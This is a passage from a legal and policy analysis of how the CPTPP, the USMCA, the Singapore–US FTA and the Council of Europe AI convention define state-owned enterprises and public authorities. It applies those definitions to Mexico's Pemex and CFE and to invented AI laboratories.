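An authority needs a rule for missing evidence, or a government could block any classification by refusing to answer. The rule works best when the party that has the records is also the one that faces a higher duty for withholding them. BYD could lower its rate for grants by opening its files, and SAIC could have tried to do the same. Geely and Tesla could not do this for batteries, because much of the missing evidence belonged to their suppliers or to the Chinese government. Geely said it had no power to make CATL answer, but it still faced a higher duty because CATL did not.

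Inspectors under an AI treaty would face the same problem if a government refused to explain its ties to its AI developers. If they then presumed that every developer belonged to the state, they would misclassify any that were independent. A fairer rule would let a developer rebut the presumption with its own contracts, board minutes and funding records, even if its government stayed silent. The treaty could also require governments to disclose their holdings in advance, as the CPTPP does for some state-owned firms.

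The presumption would also have to depend on what follows from being labelled public. In a subsidy case, finding that a supplier is a public body hurts the exporting country, so its government has a reason to produce evidence. If an AI treaty exempted state developers from a limit on training, the same presumption would reward a government for saying nothing. Under that treaty, inspectors should presume that a developer is private until its government proves otherwise.

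## The CPTPP definition: counting shares, votes and board seats

To classify Chinese banks and battery makers, the European Commission had to interpret banking laws, Communist Party rules and industry plans. Most of that evidence would be irrelevant under the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). Its Chapter 17 defines a state-owned enterprise (SOE) mainly by how many shares, votes or board seats a government holds. India's iron ore miner, about 98 per cent state-owned, would easily have met this definition if India had been a member.

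Negotiators wrote the chapter for an earlier agreement, the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), which the United States abandoned in 2017. The other 11 countries suspended some of its provisions when they turned it into the CPTPP. *Taming Leviathan as Merchant*, a law-journal article, concludes that the suspensions do not substantially affect the SOE rules, so the chapter in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text* is still the one to read.

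### The commercial filter and the three tests

Under Article 17.1, an SOE must be "principally engaged in commercial activities". It must aim to make a profit and sell goods or services in a market, in quantities and at prices it sets itself. A footnote in the Fujian Department of Commerce's *State-Owned Enterprises and Designated Monopolies* (2021), a bilingual copy of the chapter, excludes activities run on a non-profit or cost-recovery basis. Global Affairs Canada's *What does the CPTPP mean for state-owned enterprises?* gives public transport systems as an example. A national AI laboratory funded entirely by grants that released its models free would also be outside the definition, even if a ministry owned all of it.

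On a literal reading of the condition about prices, a state laboratory would not be an SOE if a ministry fixed its prices and output, because the laboratory would not be deciding them itself. In a WTO dispute, the same instructions would be strong evidence of government control. Under another footnote, rules for a whole market, such as a general price cap, do not count as government price-setting, which suggests that orders to a single firm do. A panel might well resist a reading that lets a government avoid the SOE rules by interfering more, but it would find no support in the wording.

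The chapter also does not define "principally". Suppose a state laboratory has 1,000 staff. Its chatbot business employs 300 of them and earns 60 per cent of the laboratory's income, while the other 700 do grant-funded research for the defence ministry. The laboratory is mainly commercial by income but not by staff.

A commercial enterprise is an SOE if the government meets any one of three tests:

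- **Ownership:** the government directly owns more than 50 per cent of the share capital.
- **Voting:** its ownership interests give it control over more than half of the voting rights.
- **Appointment:** it has the power to appoint a majority of the board or an equivalent body.

In the invented company Tarn Models, the government holds 60 of 100 shares, but the founders hold most of the votes. If every share represents the same amount of capital, Tarn meets the ownership test and is an SOE, even though the government cannot control it. A company can meet the appointment test without the government owning any shares, for example if a law lets a minister choose five of its nine directors.

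### Three ownership structures

In the simplest structure, a government owns all of a holding company, which owns 80 per cent of a commercial AI laboratory. The laboratory does not meet the ownership test because the government does not own its shares directly. It should meet the voting test, since the government can tell the holding company how to vote its 80 per cent, and the word "directly" appears only in the ownership test. An annex on Singapore supports this reading by referring to SOEs that a sovereign wealth fund owns or controls. That reference would make little sense if owning or controlling a company through a fund took it out of the definition.

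The definition probably covers a longer chain of ownership too. If the government owned 60 per cent of the holding company, which owned 60 per cent of the laboratory, the government would have only a 36 per cent economic interest in the laboratory. But the voting test is about control of votes, and the government could still decide how the holding company cast a majority of the laboratory's votes. This would be less certain if the holding company's other shareholders could block its decisions.

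The text is less helpful when two state funds own 30 per cent each. If the finance minister can instruct both funds, the government controls 60 per cent of the votes and the laboratory is an SOE. If one fund has independent managers, the government controls only 30 per cent. Article 17.1 does not specify whether to add the holdings together. Article 17.10, on transparency, refers to the shares that a government and its SOEs "cumulatively own". A complainant could argue from this that the total matters, and a defendant could answer that the drafters knew how to require a total and did not do so in the definition. Adding the votes seems the better reading, because the voting test depends on how many votes the government controls, not how many any one shareholder has. But each fund's votes should count only if the government controls them. *Taming Leviathan as Merchant* also treats complex crossholdings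 as a question about how the chapter will work in practice.

In the last structure, the government has 40 per cent of the shares and votes, three of nine board seats, and a special share that lets it veto a sale of the laboratory or a change of chief executive. The laboratory is not an SOE, because the veto lets the government block decisions but does not give it a majority of the votes or board seats.

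When turnout at shareholder meetings is low, a government with 40 per cent of the votes may be able to elect every director. If holders of only 70 per cent of the votes take part, for example, the government casts 57 per cent of the votes at the meeting. Its stake still fails the voting test, which counts voting rights rather than votes cast. A complainant could argue that a shareholder who reliably wins every election has the power to appoint the board, but that stretches the text, because the government would lose this power if enough other shareholders voted.

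### What the label triggers

When an SOE buys or sells commercially, it must act as a private firm in the same business would, unless it is carrying out a public service mandate. It also must not discriminate against companies, goods or services from other members. It can still charge different prices or refuse a customer for commercial reasons. For example, a state-owned laboratory could give its largest customer a discount but could not turn away a foreign company just to protect a domestic one.

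The chapter also limits "non-commercial assistance", which is help that an SOE receives because the government owns or controls it. The help may be a grant, a cheap loan or, for an AI developer, computing time below the market price. It counts if only SOEs can get it, if they are its main users or receive a disproportionate share, or if officials use their discretion to favour them. SOEs can also give the help, as when a state bank lends cheaply to a state laboratory. *The Dual-role Doctrine in the CPTPP* (Ma, 2026) argues that treating SOEs as both providers and recipients is a significant change from the WTO's subsidy rules.

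In the electric-car case, the European Commission could impose duties on both BYD and SAIC under WTO rules, regardless of who owned them. If China belonged to the CPTPP, grants to BYD would not count as non-commercial assistance, because BYD is privately controlled. Grants to the state-owned SAIC would count only if state firms got most of the money or some other preference.

Even then, the complaining country must show that the assistance caused adverse effects, such as displaced sales or significant price undercutting, or in some cases injury to a domestic industry. Unlike the WTO's subsidy agreement, the chapter covers services as well as goods, so it could apply to a state laboratory that sells access to its models abroad. But it treats any service that an SOE supplies in its own country as causing no adverse effects. A government could therefore subsidise its laboratory's domestic services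 until foreign rivals gave up on that market.

Each member must publish a list of its SOEs, or send it to the others, and update it every year. On request, it must also disclose the state's combined shares and votes in an SOE, any special shares, the officials on its board, and its revenue and assets. The OECD considers such lists particularly useful where complicated ownership structures hide the state's role, but notes that the companies they cover depend on the definition. The right to ask for details also covers only SOEs and government monopolies, so a government that denies that a company is an SOE can refuse to provide the ownership records needed to check the denial. The veto in the example above would probably never be disclosed this way.

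### Governmental authority as a separate matter

The Appellate Body defined a public body by its governmental authority. The CPTPP covers such authority in a separate rule, Article 17.3, which applies when a government delegates it to an SOE, a designated monopoly or a "state enterprise", a wider category that includes non-commercial enterprises. The government must ensure that the entity complies with the whole agreement when it uses that authority, for example to grant licences, expropriate property, approve commercial transactions or impose fees.

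Article 17.3 is about conduct, so if a state laboratory also licensed other companies' models, the rule would apply to its licensing decisions but not to its ordinary sales. China argued for a somewhat similar link between authority and conduct in its second WTO dispute with the United States, but the Appellate Body rejected it. That link is easier to accept in the CPTPP because the commercial rules already cover an SOE's sales.

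Article 17.3 does not cover every private company with public powers. If the government sold all its shares in Tarn but let the company keep a legal power to forbid the sale of other companies' models, Tarn would be outside the article unless it was a designated monopoly. Other chapters might still apply.

In the rest of Chapter 17, governmental work also tends to free a company from obligations. The chapter excludes government procurement, allows an SOE to work exclusively for its own government for governmental purposes, and exempts services supplied in the exercise of governmental authority from its main rules. This makes sense in a trade agreement, which deals with competition in markets. An AI treaty that copied the definition would leave out a state laboratory that builds models only for the army, and other governments may worry about that kind of developer most.

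### Exemptions by size, owner and country

Most of the chapter does not apply to an SOE if its annual commercial revenue was below a threshold in any one of the previous three financial years. The threshold started at 200 million special drawing rights (SDRs, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or somewhat under $300 million. Every three years, members adjust it by the weighted inflation rate of the currencies that make up the SDR.

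This exemption is generous to fast-growing companies. A state laboratory that earned 150 million, 600 million and 2 billion SDRs in successive years would still be exempt in the fourth year, because its revenue was below the threshold in one of the three. Because spending does not count, a government could put billions of dollars into training a model and the laboratory would remain exempt until its revenue had reached the threshold three years in a row.

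The other main exemptions depend on the owner or the country.

| Exempt group | Effect | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign wealth funds | Most of the chapter does not apply to the fund itself. | The fund must belong to an international forum of such funds or endorse agreed principles. The limits on non-commercial assistance still apply to help that it provides. |
| Independent pension funds | Most of the chapter does not apply to the fund or to companies it owns or controls. | The government must not direct the fund's investments. |
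| SOEs of states, provinces and cities | Nine original members each list rules that do not apply to these firms. | The lists differ. Vietnam's removes the commercial, non-discrimination and transparency rules, and part of the limits on assistance. |
| Companies of Singapore's wealth funds | The commercial and non-discrimination rules do not apply. | Some limits on assistance return if the state or a fund has recently chosen most of the board or senior managers, or actively directed the business in breach of the chapter. |
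| Two Malaysian savings funds, one of them for Muslim pilgrims | Most of the chapter does not apply to the funds or their companies. | The government must not direct the funds' investments. |
| Activities on each member's own list | The commercial, non-discrimination and assistance rules do not apply. | Some of Vietnam's entries also remove transparency duties, in one case only temporarily. |

Brunei, Malaysia and Vietnam also negotiated a higher revenue threshold of 500 million SDRs for their first five years in the agreement.

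These exemptions bring back some of the questions that counting shares seemed to avoid. Turkey's steelmaker Erdemir, about half owned by a military pension fund, would be mostly exempt if Turkey were a member and the fund were independent. But the fund's independence would depend on whether the government directed its investments, which is close to what the parties disputed at the WTO. Under a footnote, having government officials on a fund's board is not enough to prove such direction. Singapore's exemption likewise depends on whether the state has used its control, which is similar to what the Appellate Body asked about India's iron ore miner.

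The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, praises the basic rules as simple and well designed but argues that the members' exemptions let most existing SOEs operate with little regard for them. It also objects that requiring a controlling interest leaves out many companies that receive special treatment from the state. The exemptions are political bargains, but this second problem lies in the definition, so removing every exemption would still not bring in a company in which the state has a 40 per cent holding and a veto.

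### Questions, answers and adverse inferences

A definition based on shareholdings still fails if a government will not disclose who holds the shares. Annex 17-B therefore lets each side put written questions to the other in disputes about the commercial, non-discrimination and assistance rules. The complaining country has 15 days after a panel is set up to send its questions, and the other side has 30 days to answer. The complainant then has 15 days to send follow-up questions, and the other side has another 30 days to reply. The two rounds take at most 90 days unless the parties or the panel change the timetable.

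A country that thinks the other has not cooperated can report this to the panel, and the accused country may reply. The panel considers whether the questions were reasonable and how hard the other side tried to answer them. If it finds that a country did not cooperate, it "should draw adverse inferences". A government that refused to explain who instructed the two state funds might therefore face a finding that it controlled both. It also could not easily hold back documents and produce only the useful ones later, because the panel may not ask for extra information that would help a country if that country's own failure to cooperate is the reason it is missing.

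This is fairer than the facts-available rule in one respect, because a panel draws the inference rather than an agency of the complaining country. The inference also counts against the government that failed to answer, whereas Geely faced a higher EU duty partly because CATL did not answer. But Annex 17-B does not apply to a dispute that is only about transparency. If a country left a company off its SOE list, another member could use the procedure only if it also had a complaint about the company's trade or the assistance the company received.

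### Could China meet the chapter?

China applied to join the CPTPP in September 2021. Zhang, who formerly worked on private-sector development at the World Bank, had argued in *If China Is to Join the CPTPP* (2020) that the SOE rules would not be an obstacle. Ma is also fairly optimistic and describes China's recent reforms of SOE governance, transparency and competition review as incremental steps towards the CPTPP's standards.

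The exemptions give this view some support. If China negotiated the terms Vietnam got for its local SOEs, the commercial rules would not apply to a city-owned company such as SAIC. When it joined the WTO in 2001, China also promised that its state firms would buy and sell on commercial considerations, so that part of the chapter would not be entirely new to China.

China would find the rules on non-commercial assistance harder to meet. Loans from state banks to state firms are central to the chapter, and the US and EU investigations both found that Chinese state banks lent according to industrial policy. The disclosure rules would also require China to make a large change in practice. In the second dispute with the United States, China often left questions about its suppliers unanswered, and under Annex 17-B a panel could draw adverse inferences from a similar failure to answer.

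The appointment test raises a problem peculiar to China. If the Communist Party effectively chooses a company's directors, a complainant must show that the Party's power belongs to the Chinese state. The US Department of Commerce needed a long paper to show this. The issue would not arise for a company in which the state owns 70 per cent of the shares, but it could matter for companies with small state holdings.

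The definition would cover most large Chinese state firms with little dispute. Whether China could meet the chapter therefore depends more on how many exemptions the members would grant and whether they trusted China to disclose what it owns. OECD's *How preferential trade agreements address market distortions from state enterprises* notes more generally that jurisdictions with larger subsidies to and through state firms have not yet signed relevant agreements.

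China's application has made little visible progress. The CPTPP's *Joint Ministerial Statement on the occasion of the Ninth Commission Meeting* (2025) named four suitable candidates (Uruguay, the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines and Indonesia) but not China, although it left room for other requests. Members started with Uruguay, and on 27 November 2026 they agreed to open talks with the other three, according to Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026). The next difficult test of the chapter may therefore be Indonesia or the Emirates, whose governments also own large companies and investment funds.

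### Little use so far, and a possible new definition

Members seem to have used the chapter mostly for paperwork. At a November 2023 meeting of the CPTPP committee on state-owned enterprises, nobody raised a problem with how the chapter was working. The chair reminded members to send in their SOE lists, and New Zealand reported one new company on its own initiative. The chapter also required members to negotiate within five years on extending its rules to more subnational SOEs. That deadline was weeks away, and the committee was still discussing when to hold the talks.

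DFAT's *2025 Committee Reports* record that Canada had proposed amending the definition as part of a general review of the agreement. In November 2025 ministers endorsed only a study of whether "modern treaty practice" and OECD guidelines made a change necessary. SOEs were not among the subjects they chose for negotiation, or among the talks that members agreed to launch in Hanoi a year later. The treaties for the study to consider presumably include the USMCA, to which Canada and Mexico also belong. The USMCA can treat a company as an SOE when the government controls it through a minority stake.

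## The USMCA definition: control through a minority stake, and Mexico's energy companies

Under the CPTPP, an AI laboratory is not an SOE if the government has only 40 per cent of the votes and a veto over major decisions. It might be one under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement on 1 July 2020. Chapter 22 of the USMCA keeps much of the CPTPP's approach, including the condition that an SOE be mainly commercial and an exemption for firms with low revenue, but it adds a test for control through a minority stake. Mexico has since made a different part of the definition harder to apply by changing the legal purpose of its state oil and electricity companies.

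### What Article 22.1 adds

Under Article 22.1, a mainly commercial enterprise is an SOE if a government meets any one of four tests. Three resemble the CPTPP's tests of shares, votes and board appointments. The other test is new and applies when a government has the power to control the enterprise through some other kind of stake, such as an indirect or minority holding.

The ownership test also counts shares that a government holds indirectly, unlike the CPTPP's test. Under a footnote, a state enterprise at each level of the ownership chain must own the next company or control it through ownership interests, either alone or together with other state enterprises. Suppose two state funds each own 30 per cent of a laboratory. If both funds are state enterprises, their holdings probably count together as 60 per cent, without a complainant having to show that one minister instructs them both.

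The chain breaks wherever the state lacks control. Suppose a state holding company owns 15 per cent of an investment firm and has no say in running it. Even if that firm owns all of a laboratory, the laboratory is not an SOE.

### Power to control, or ordinary protection?

Under another footnote, a government with a minority stake has enough power if, through that stake, it "can determine or direct important matters" at the company. A panel must consider all relevant legal and factual elements case by case. These may include power over commercial operations (such as major spending and investments), share issues and large debt offerings, or a restructuring, merger or dissolution.

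The word "can" makes control through a minority stake easier to prove under the USMCA than meaningful control is at the WTO. In the dispute over India's iron ore miner, the Appellate Body asked whether the government had used its control. Under the USMCA, a complainant could prove control with a shareholder agreement that gives the government that power, even if the government has never used it.

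The footnote excludes "minority shareholder protections". Small investors often have the right to block a few decisions that could ruin their investment, such as a merger on bad terms or an issue of new shares that dilutes their stake. Without the exclusion, many ordinary state investments would make companies SOEs. But mergers and share issues are also on the footnote's list of important matters, and the chapter gives no test for telling a protection from a power to control. The best guide is probably the phrase "determine or direct". A right to refuse a merger would then count as a protection, unless the investor could also make the company merge.

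Suppose a government owns 40 per cent of a commercial AI laboratory, and a shareholder agreement lets it set the budget for major spending and decide on mergers. The laboratory is an SOE, even if private shareholders hold the other 60 per cent and elect most of the board. If the government could only block mergers, the laboratory would probably count as private.

A veto over spending is harder to classify. If the government can refuse any expense above $50 million, and every large training run costs more than that, the laboratory cannot train a new model without the government's approval. The government could then bargain over what the laboratory trains. A panel could reasonably treat this as power to direct major investments, though the defending government would reply that a veto does not let it order the laboratory to train a model.

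The USMCA test may also cover a government that has 40 per cent of the votes but wins every board election because many other shareholders do not vote. The CPTPP test is based on voting rights, so low turnout hardly matters there, but a USMCA panel can weigh it among other facts.

A 10 per cent stake in a laboratory meets none of the four tests if the government only collects dividends and votes at annual meetings. But the chapter sets no minimum stake, so the laboratory would be an SOE if the same 10 per cent came with a special share that let a minister set the laboratory's training budget.

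David Gantz, quoted in Rice University's *Watch for trade deal's impact on state-owned businesses, says Baker Institute expert*, wrote that many observers prefer the USMCA's "bright-line rules" to the WTO's vague "public body". That phrase fairly describes the tests based on shares, votes and directors, but the minority test is much less clear. A government that negotiates a few special rights with its 40 per cent stake may not know whether it has created an SOE.

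### Control without ownership

Under the minority test, the state's power to control an enterprise must come "through an ownership interest". A defence ministry might be a laboratory's only customer and specify every model by contract. A regulator might be able to withdraw the laboratory's licence, or a minister might have enough influence over the founders to change their plans. Any of these could give the state more control than a 40 per cent shareholding, but none would make the laboratory an SOE. The instruction to consider all the facts does not change this, because the facts must show what the government can do as an owner.

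The appointment test has no such condition, so if a law or contract let the ministry choose most of the directors, the laboratory would be an SOE even if the state owned no shares.

Leaving out contracts and regulation makes sense in a trade agreement, since a wider definition could classify defence contractors and heavily regulated utilities as SOEs. The USMCA fills part of the gap with a rule about conduct, under which a government provides non-commercial assistance indirectly if it entrusts or directs a private enterprise to give it. A private bank's cheap loan to a state laboratory, made on a ministry's orders, would therefore be covered, though the bank would not become an SOE.

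USTR has also drafted treaty language on non-market practices that goes further in covering private companies. It applies when a government pressures private firms over commercial decisions, or places public or ruling-party officials inside them to influence those decisions. Because the draft lists government actions, a complainant would not have to classify the firm as public or private before objecting.

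### Singapore and the 20 per cent presumption

The older US free trade agreement with Singapore, reproduced in the World Trade Institute's *Singapore – United States FTA* (2003), shifts the burden of proof for minority stakes. It defines a Singaporean government enterprise as one in which the government has "effective influence", which includes substantial influence over a company's management or operation. The agreement presumes effective influence when the government and its enterprises own more than 20 per cent and up to 50 per cent of the voting securities and have the largest block of votes.

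The presumption is rebuttable. A complainant normally has to prove government influence, and loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Under the presumption, it has to prove only the size of the government's stake and that nobody else has a larger one. Singapore then loses unless it shows that it lacks effective influence.

Suppose a state fund owns 30 per cent of a laboratory and two founders own 25 per cent each. The fund has the largest block, so the presumption applies. Singapore could try to rebut it with an agreement that the founders will always vote together, or with minutes showing that they regularly outvoted the fund. If the founders owned 35 per cent each, the presumption would not apply, but the complainant could still try to prove effective influence.

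Like the one Pauwelyn proposed for the WTO, this presumption works best when the government has the records, and it is harsher on a government that really is passive. A WTO panel rejected the US Commerce Department's own presumption about majority-owned Chinese firms, but Singapore had agreed to this one in a treaty.

But it had not obtained the same rule for the United States. A US government enterprise is one that the government owns or controls through ownership interests, so the presumption does not help prove that a US company is a government enterprise.

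The table applies the three definitions to some invented commercial laboratories. In each, the government appoints no more than a minority of the board.

| Government's position | CPTPP | USMCA | Singapore's side of the US agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent, the largest block, with power over major spending and mergers | Not an SOE | SOE | Presumed, and hard to rebut |
| 30 per cent, the largest block, with no special rights | Not an SOE | SOE only if the complainant proves power to direct important matters | Presumed unless Singapore rebuts it |
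| 10 per cent, passive | Not an SOE | Not an SOE | Not presumed, and hard to prove |
| No shares, but a contract that dictates which models to build | Not an SOE | Not an SOE | Arguable, since "substantial influence" may not require shares |

### Pemex and CFE change their purpose

Mexico's government owns both Petróleos Mexicanos (Pemex), its national oil company, and the Federal Electricity Commission (CFE), its electricity company. It is less clear whether they are still "principally engaged in commercial activities", because Mexico has changed their purpose.

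A 2013 reform turned Pemex and CFE into "productive state enterprises". *Mexico Restructures the Electricity Sector* (González Estrada, Campuzano and Bierzwinsky, 2024) describes these as fully competitive. President Claudia Sheinbaum reversed this change with a decree of 31 October 2024 that amended Articles 25, 27 and 28 of the constitution. The companies are now "state-owned public enterprises" (Greenberg Traurig, 2024). According to *Mexico's Constitutional Amendment on Strategic Areas and Companies* (Lujambio, Olguin and Riojas, 2024), their new status means they no longer have to follow best practices. The amendments also closed electricity transmission and distribution to private companies.

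The energy secretary, Luz Elena González Escobar, said the 2013 reform had made the companies' resources a commodity. Mexico Daily Post's *President Claudia Sheinbaum signs decree returning CFE and Pemex to the people* (2024) reports her view that the new status would prioritise continuous, secure and accessible service. For electricity, the new reform emphasises energy security, self-sufficiency and the lowest possible cost over "purely profit-driven criteria", according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026).

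Further laws followed on 18 March 2025. At least 54 per cent of the electricity sent to the national grid must now come from CFE plants, according to the International Trade Administration's *Mexico Energy Sector Reform*. Pemex became part of the federal administration under the energy ministry, though it kept its own assets and managerial independence. Mondaq notes that civil and commercial law may still govern some of its activities.

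Like the CPTPP, the USMCA does not count non-profit or cost-recovery work as commercial. Mexico could argue that CFE's work is now non-commercial, since a company told to supply electricity at the lowest possible cost may charge only enough to cover its expenses. The definition also requires a company to determine its own prices, so if officials set prices for CFE individually, Mexico could argue that CFE does not meet this requirement either.

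The argument has limits, because "purely" allows some profit and the footnote is about how an enterprise operates. A panel should therefore look at CFE's prices and accounts as well as its constitutional mandate. The argument is weaker still for Pemex, which sells oil and fuel in competition with private companies. An oil company can put national supply first and still try to make money on most of what it sells. Pemex therefore probably remains mainly commercial, while CFE's status is less certain.

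A government could try the same change with an AI laboratory by replacing its profit target with a duty to provide cheap public access to models. The laboratory would keep the same owner, staff and customers.

### The annexes use the old name

Besides its general definition, the USMCA has a separate provision for these two companies. Annex 22-E applies the chapter to the "State Productive Enterprises" in Mexico's constitutional decree of December 2013, and to their subsidiaries and affiliates. Mexico has since abolished that category.

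The better reading of the annex is that it identifies particular companies by citing a dated decree, and that renaming them does not take them out of the treaty. Mexico could argue that the annex now refers to nothing, but that reading would let it end an international obligation by amending its own constitution. Some questions about purpose remain even with the annex, because the duty to buy and sell commercially applies to an SOE only "when engaging in commercial activities".

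Pemex also has a reason to keep its old label of State Productive Enterprise. Chapter 22 goes beyond the CPTPP by prohibiting outright some kinds of aid to SOEs that mainly make or sell goods other than electricity. For example, state lenders may not lend to an uncreditworthy SOE, and the government may not aid an insolvent one without a credible restructuring plan. Annex 22-F exempts oil and gas companies among the State Productive Enterprises from these prohibitions if their survival is at risk and the aid is solely to restore them to viability and let them fulfil their mandate.

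If Mexico argued that Pemex was no longer a State Productive Enterprise, it could lose this exemption. Pemex might still be an SOE under the general definition, so Mexico would be subject to the prohibitions without the right to rescue Pemex. Even with the exemption, another country can complain if the aid causes adverse effects such as lost sales. CFE does not need the exemption because the prohibitions exclude electricity. The prohibitions also would not normally cover a laboratory that mainly sells access to its models, since that is a service.

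CFE may have obligations even if it is not an SOE. The chapter has separate rules for a "designated monopoly", the sole provider or buyer that a government has chosen for a market, and these apply whether or not the entity seeks a profit. CFE's exclusive position in transmission and distribution appears to fit this definition. If so, CFE would have to treat foreign suppliers and customers without discrimination, and it could not use the grid for anticompetitive practices in electricity generation. Mexico's lists of exempt activities and measures could narrow these duties.

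Under Annex 22-E, most of the chapter does not apply to a separate company that Pemex and private investors set up for one project, but Mexico must ensure that the company follows the commercial and assistance rules. A contractual partnership with no legal entity of its own is outside the chapter altogether.

### Complaints about favouritism

The United States and Canada began formal consultations with Mexico in July 2022. According to BNamericas, they alleged that Mexico harmed their energy companies by favouring Pemex and CFE, partly by delaying permits for private electricity companies. They also objected to a policy that made users of the gas transport network buy gas only from the two state companies. The International Trade Administration's *Mexico Country Commercial Guide* notes that several US companies left the market as a result.

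Mexico's supreme court ruled against the electricity measures in February 2024, but the October reform then changed the constitution. The consultations have not produced a ruling on whether Pemex or CFE is an SOE, and that question may not have been the main disagreement. OPIS's *Energy Barriers in Mexico Raise Concerns Ahead of USMCA Review* (2026) reports that Mexico has defended its regulations as consistent with the USMCA, which is different from denying that the rules apply to the companies.

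Classification is only part of the problem, as the permit complaint shows, because a regulator can damage a state company's rivals without giving that company any money. Chapter 22 therefore requires bodies that regulate SOEs to treat private competitors impartially.

The American Petroleum Institute, a US industry group, told USTR that Mexico had not met its Chapter 22 commitments. It wanted Mexico to grant pending permits and restore a pricing rule aimed at Pemex's market power. It also asked Mexico to stop Pemex employees from acting as de facto law enforcement, Opportimes reported. If Mexico delegated that authority to Pemex, the chapter's separate rule on governmental powers would apply, whatever the company's commercial purpose.

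### The 2026 joint review

The USMCA expires after 16 years unless all three countries extend it, and they had to jointly review it on 1 July 2026. Before the review, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, criticised Mexico's reforms "to renationalize its energy sector". In his *Opening Statement for House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees* (2025), he listed Mexican energy policies among the issues to resolve before he would recommend renewal. He did not propose a new definition of an SOE.

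At the review, the United States refused to renew the agreement "in its current form", according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). Mexico and Canada supported an extension. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) explains that the agreement remains in force until July 2036, with a review every year unless the three leaders agree to extend it. Chapter 22, including its references to State Productive Enterprises, therefore did not change.

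SOEs received little visible attention in the separate talks between the United States and Mexico. González's *EU y México debatirán sobre agricultura y energía* (2026) reported that the June round would focus on agriculture and energy, but White & Case's summary of the topics covered mentions only agriculture. The July round dealt with economic security, labour, agriculture, electronic payments, metals and cars, according to USTR's *Joint Statement from Ambassador Jamieson Greer and Mexican Secretary of Economy* (2026). El Financiero's *Termina tercera ronda para revisar el T-MEC con avances* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to meet again in Washington in September.

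Mexico's energy reform may nevertheless come up at each annual review. Gante (2026) points out in *La reforma energética de 2024 enfrentará un escrutinio constante* that energy investors may need up to 30 years to recover their money, so repeated reviews add to the risk of the projects the reform was meant to attract.

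## The Council of Europe's AI convention: an AI treaty that already draws the line

Under the USMCA, a laboratory with no state shareholder can stay outside the SOE definition even if a ministry decides by contract which models it builds. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024 but is not yet in force, would treat the laboratory's work for the ministry much like the ministry's own. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Marcu, 2024) calls it the first binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, sponsored the talks. The convention sorts developers and users of AI partly by whom they work for, and its test does not mention shares, votes or board seats.

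### Two levels of obligation

The convention covers activities in the "lifecycle" of an AI system, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 3 sets two levels of obligation (Council of Europe, 2024). A country that joins (a "party") must apply the convention to such activities by public authorities and by private actors acting on their behalf. When other private actors carry out these activities, the party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose.

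Each party chooses how to meet this lighter duty and declares its choice when it signs or ratifies. It can also apply the convention's main obligations, including those on transparency, accountability and remedies, to private actors, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It may amend the declaration at any time, so a party that began with full coverage of companies could later reduce it. A party cannot leave companies out altogether, because the convention allows no reservations except one about the internal structure of federal states. A party that chooses other measures is still bound by its existing human-rights obligations.

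The "other measures" can be quite weak. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), they need not include new legislation and may be administrative or voluntary. A government could perhaps rely on a code of conduct that AI companies agree to follow.

The obligations for the public sector are also loose. Under the same report, parties can meet them with existing laws, administrative measures or even non-binding guidance, adjusted to the level of risk. The main difference between the sectors is who decides what the measures must achieve. The convention's own principles and rules on remedies apply if a ministry's system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, but a party that chose "other measures" for the private sector has much more freedom to decide what protection the same person gets if a private bank's system wrongly refuses them a loan.

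### What counts as a public authority

Article 3 does not define "public authority", but the Council of Europe's explanatory report sets out the drafters' shared understanding of the term, which they took from a 1984 recommendation on the liability of public bodies. It covers any entity of public law, at any level from a city to a supranational body, and any private person "when exercising prerogatives of official authority". The report may help readers understand the convention, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.

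The definition therefore treats a public-law entity as a public authority in everything it does, much as the WTO's subsidy rules treat a public body. It treats a private company as a public authority only while the company uses official powers, which is close to Article 5 of the ILC articles on state responsibility. If a statute let the invented company Tarn Models test other companies' models and forbid their sale, Tarn would be a public authority when it did so but not when it sold its own chatbot.

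The government's 60 of Tarn's 100 shares would not affect its classification. A company formed under ordinary company law is usually a private-law entity even if the state owns all of it, so a wholly state-owned laboratory selling models to the public could well count as a private actor. The same laboratory would probably be a public authority if the state had set it up by statute as a public agency. A government can therefore influence the classification by choosing the legal form, which may be even easier than selling shares.

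The trade and AI tests can diverge, as they might in Mexico, which helped negotiate the convention but has not signed it. Mexico's energy reforms weakened the case for calling CFE a state-owned enterprise under the USMCA. But they also brought Pemex into the federal administration, which probably moved it closer to being a public authority in the convention's sense.

### A ministry among the customers

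The phrase "acting on their behalf" is hardest to apply to a company that builds one model for many customers. Suppose a company spends $200 million training a general model and sells access to banks, schools and shops. A year later, a welfare ministry pays it $5 million to adapt the model to sort benefit claims. The company trains the model further on the ministry's records (fine-tuning), tests the result and runs it for the ministry.

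The company is fairly clearly doing the adaptation on the ministry's behalf. The explanatory report gives work under a contract with a public authority as an example of acting on its behalf, and it counts fine-tuning as part of an AI system's lifecycle. The convention can therefore apply in full to this work, while the company's sales to banks and shops come under the lighter duty.

The original training is harder to classify. If the general model learned to associate certain surnames with fraud, the welfare system may have the same flaw, even though the company trained the model before the ministry approached it. The better reading is that the original training stays under the lighter duty, because Article 3 refers to activities that private actors undertake on an authority's behalf, and a company can hardly act on behalf of a customer it does not yet have. One could argue instead that a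 public purchase brings all the work behind the product under the stricter duty, since the explanatory report also mentions "public procurement and contracting".

The convention covers the ministry's use of the system no matter who trained the model, so the ministry would still have to deal with the bias. It could make the company disclose how it trained the model, or buy from someone else. That may work for a large ministry with several suppliers. A small country's ministry buying from one of a handful of foreign developers would probably have to accept whatever information the developer offered.

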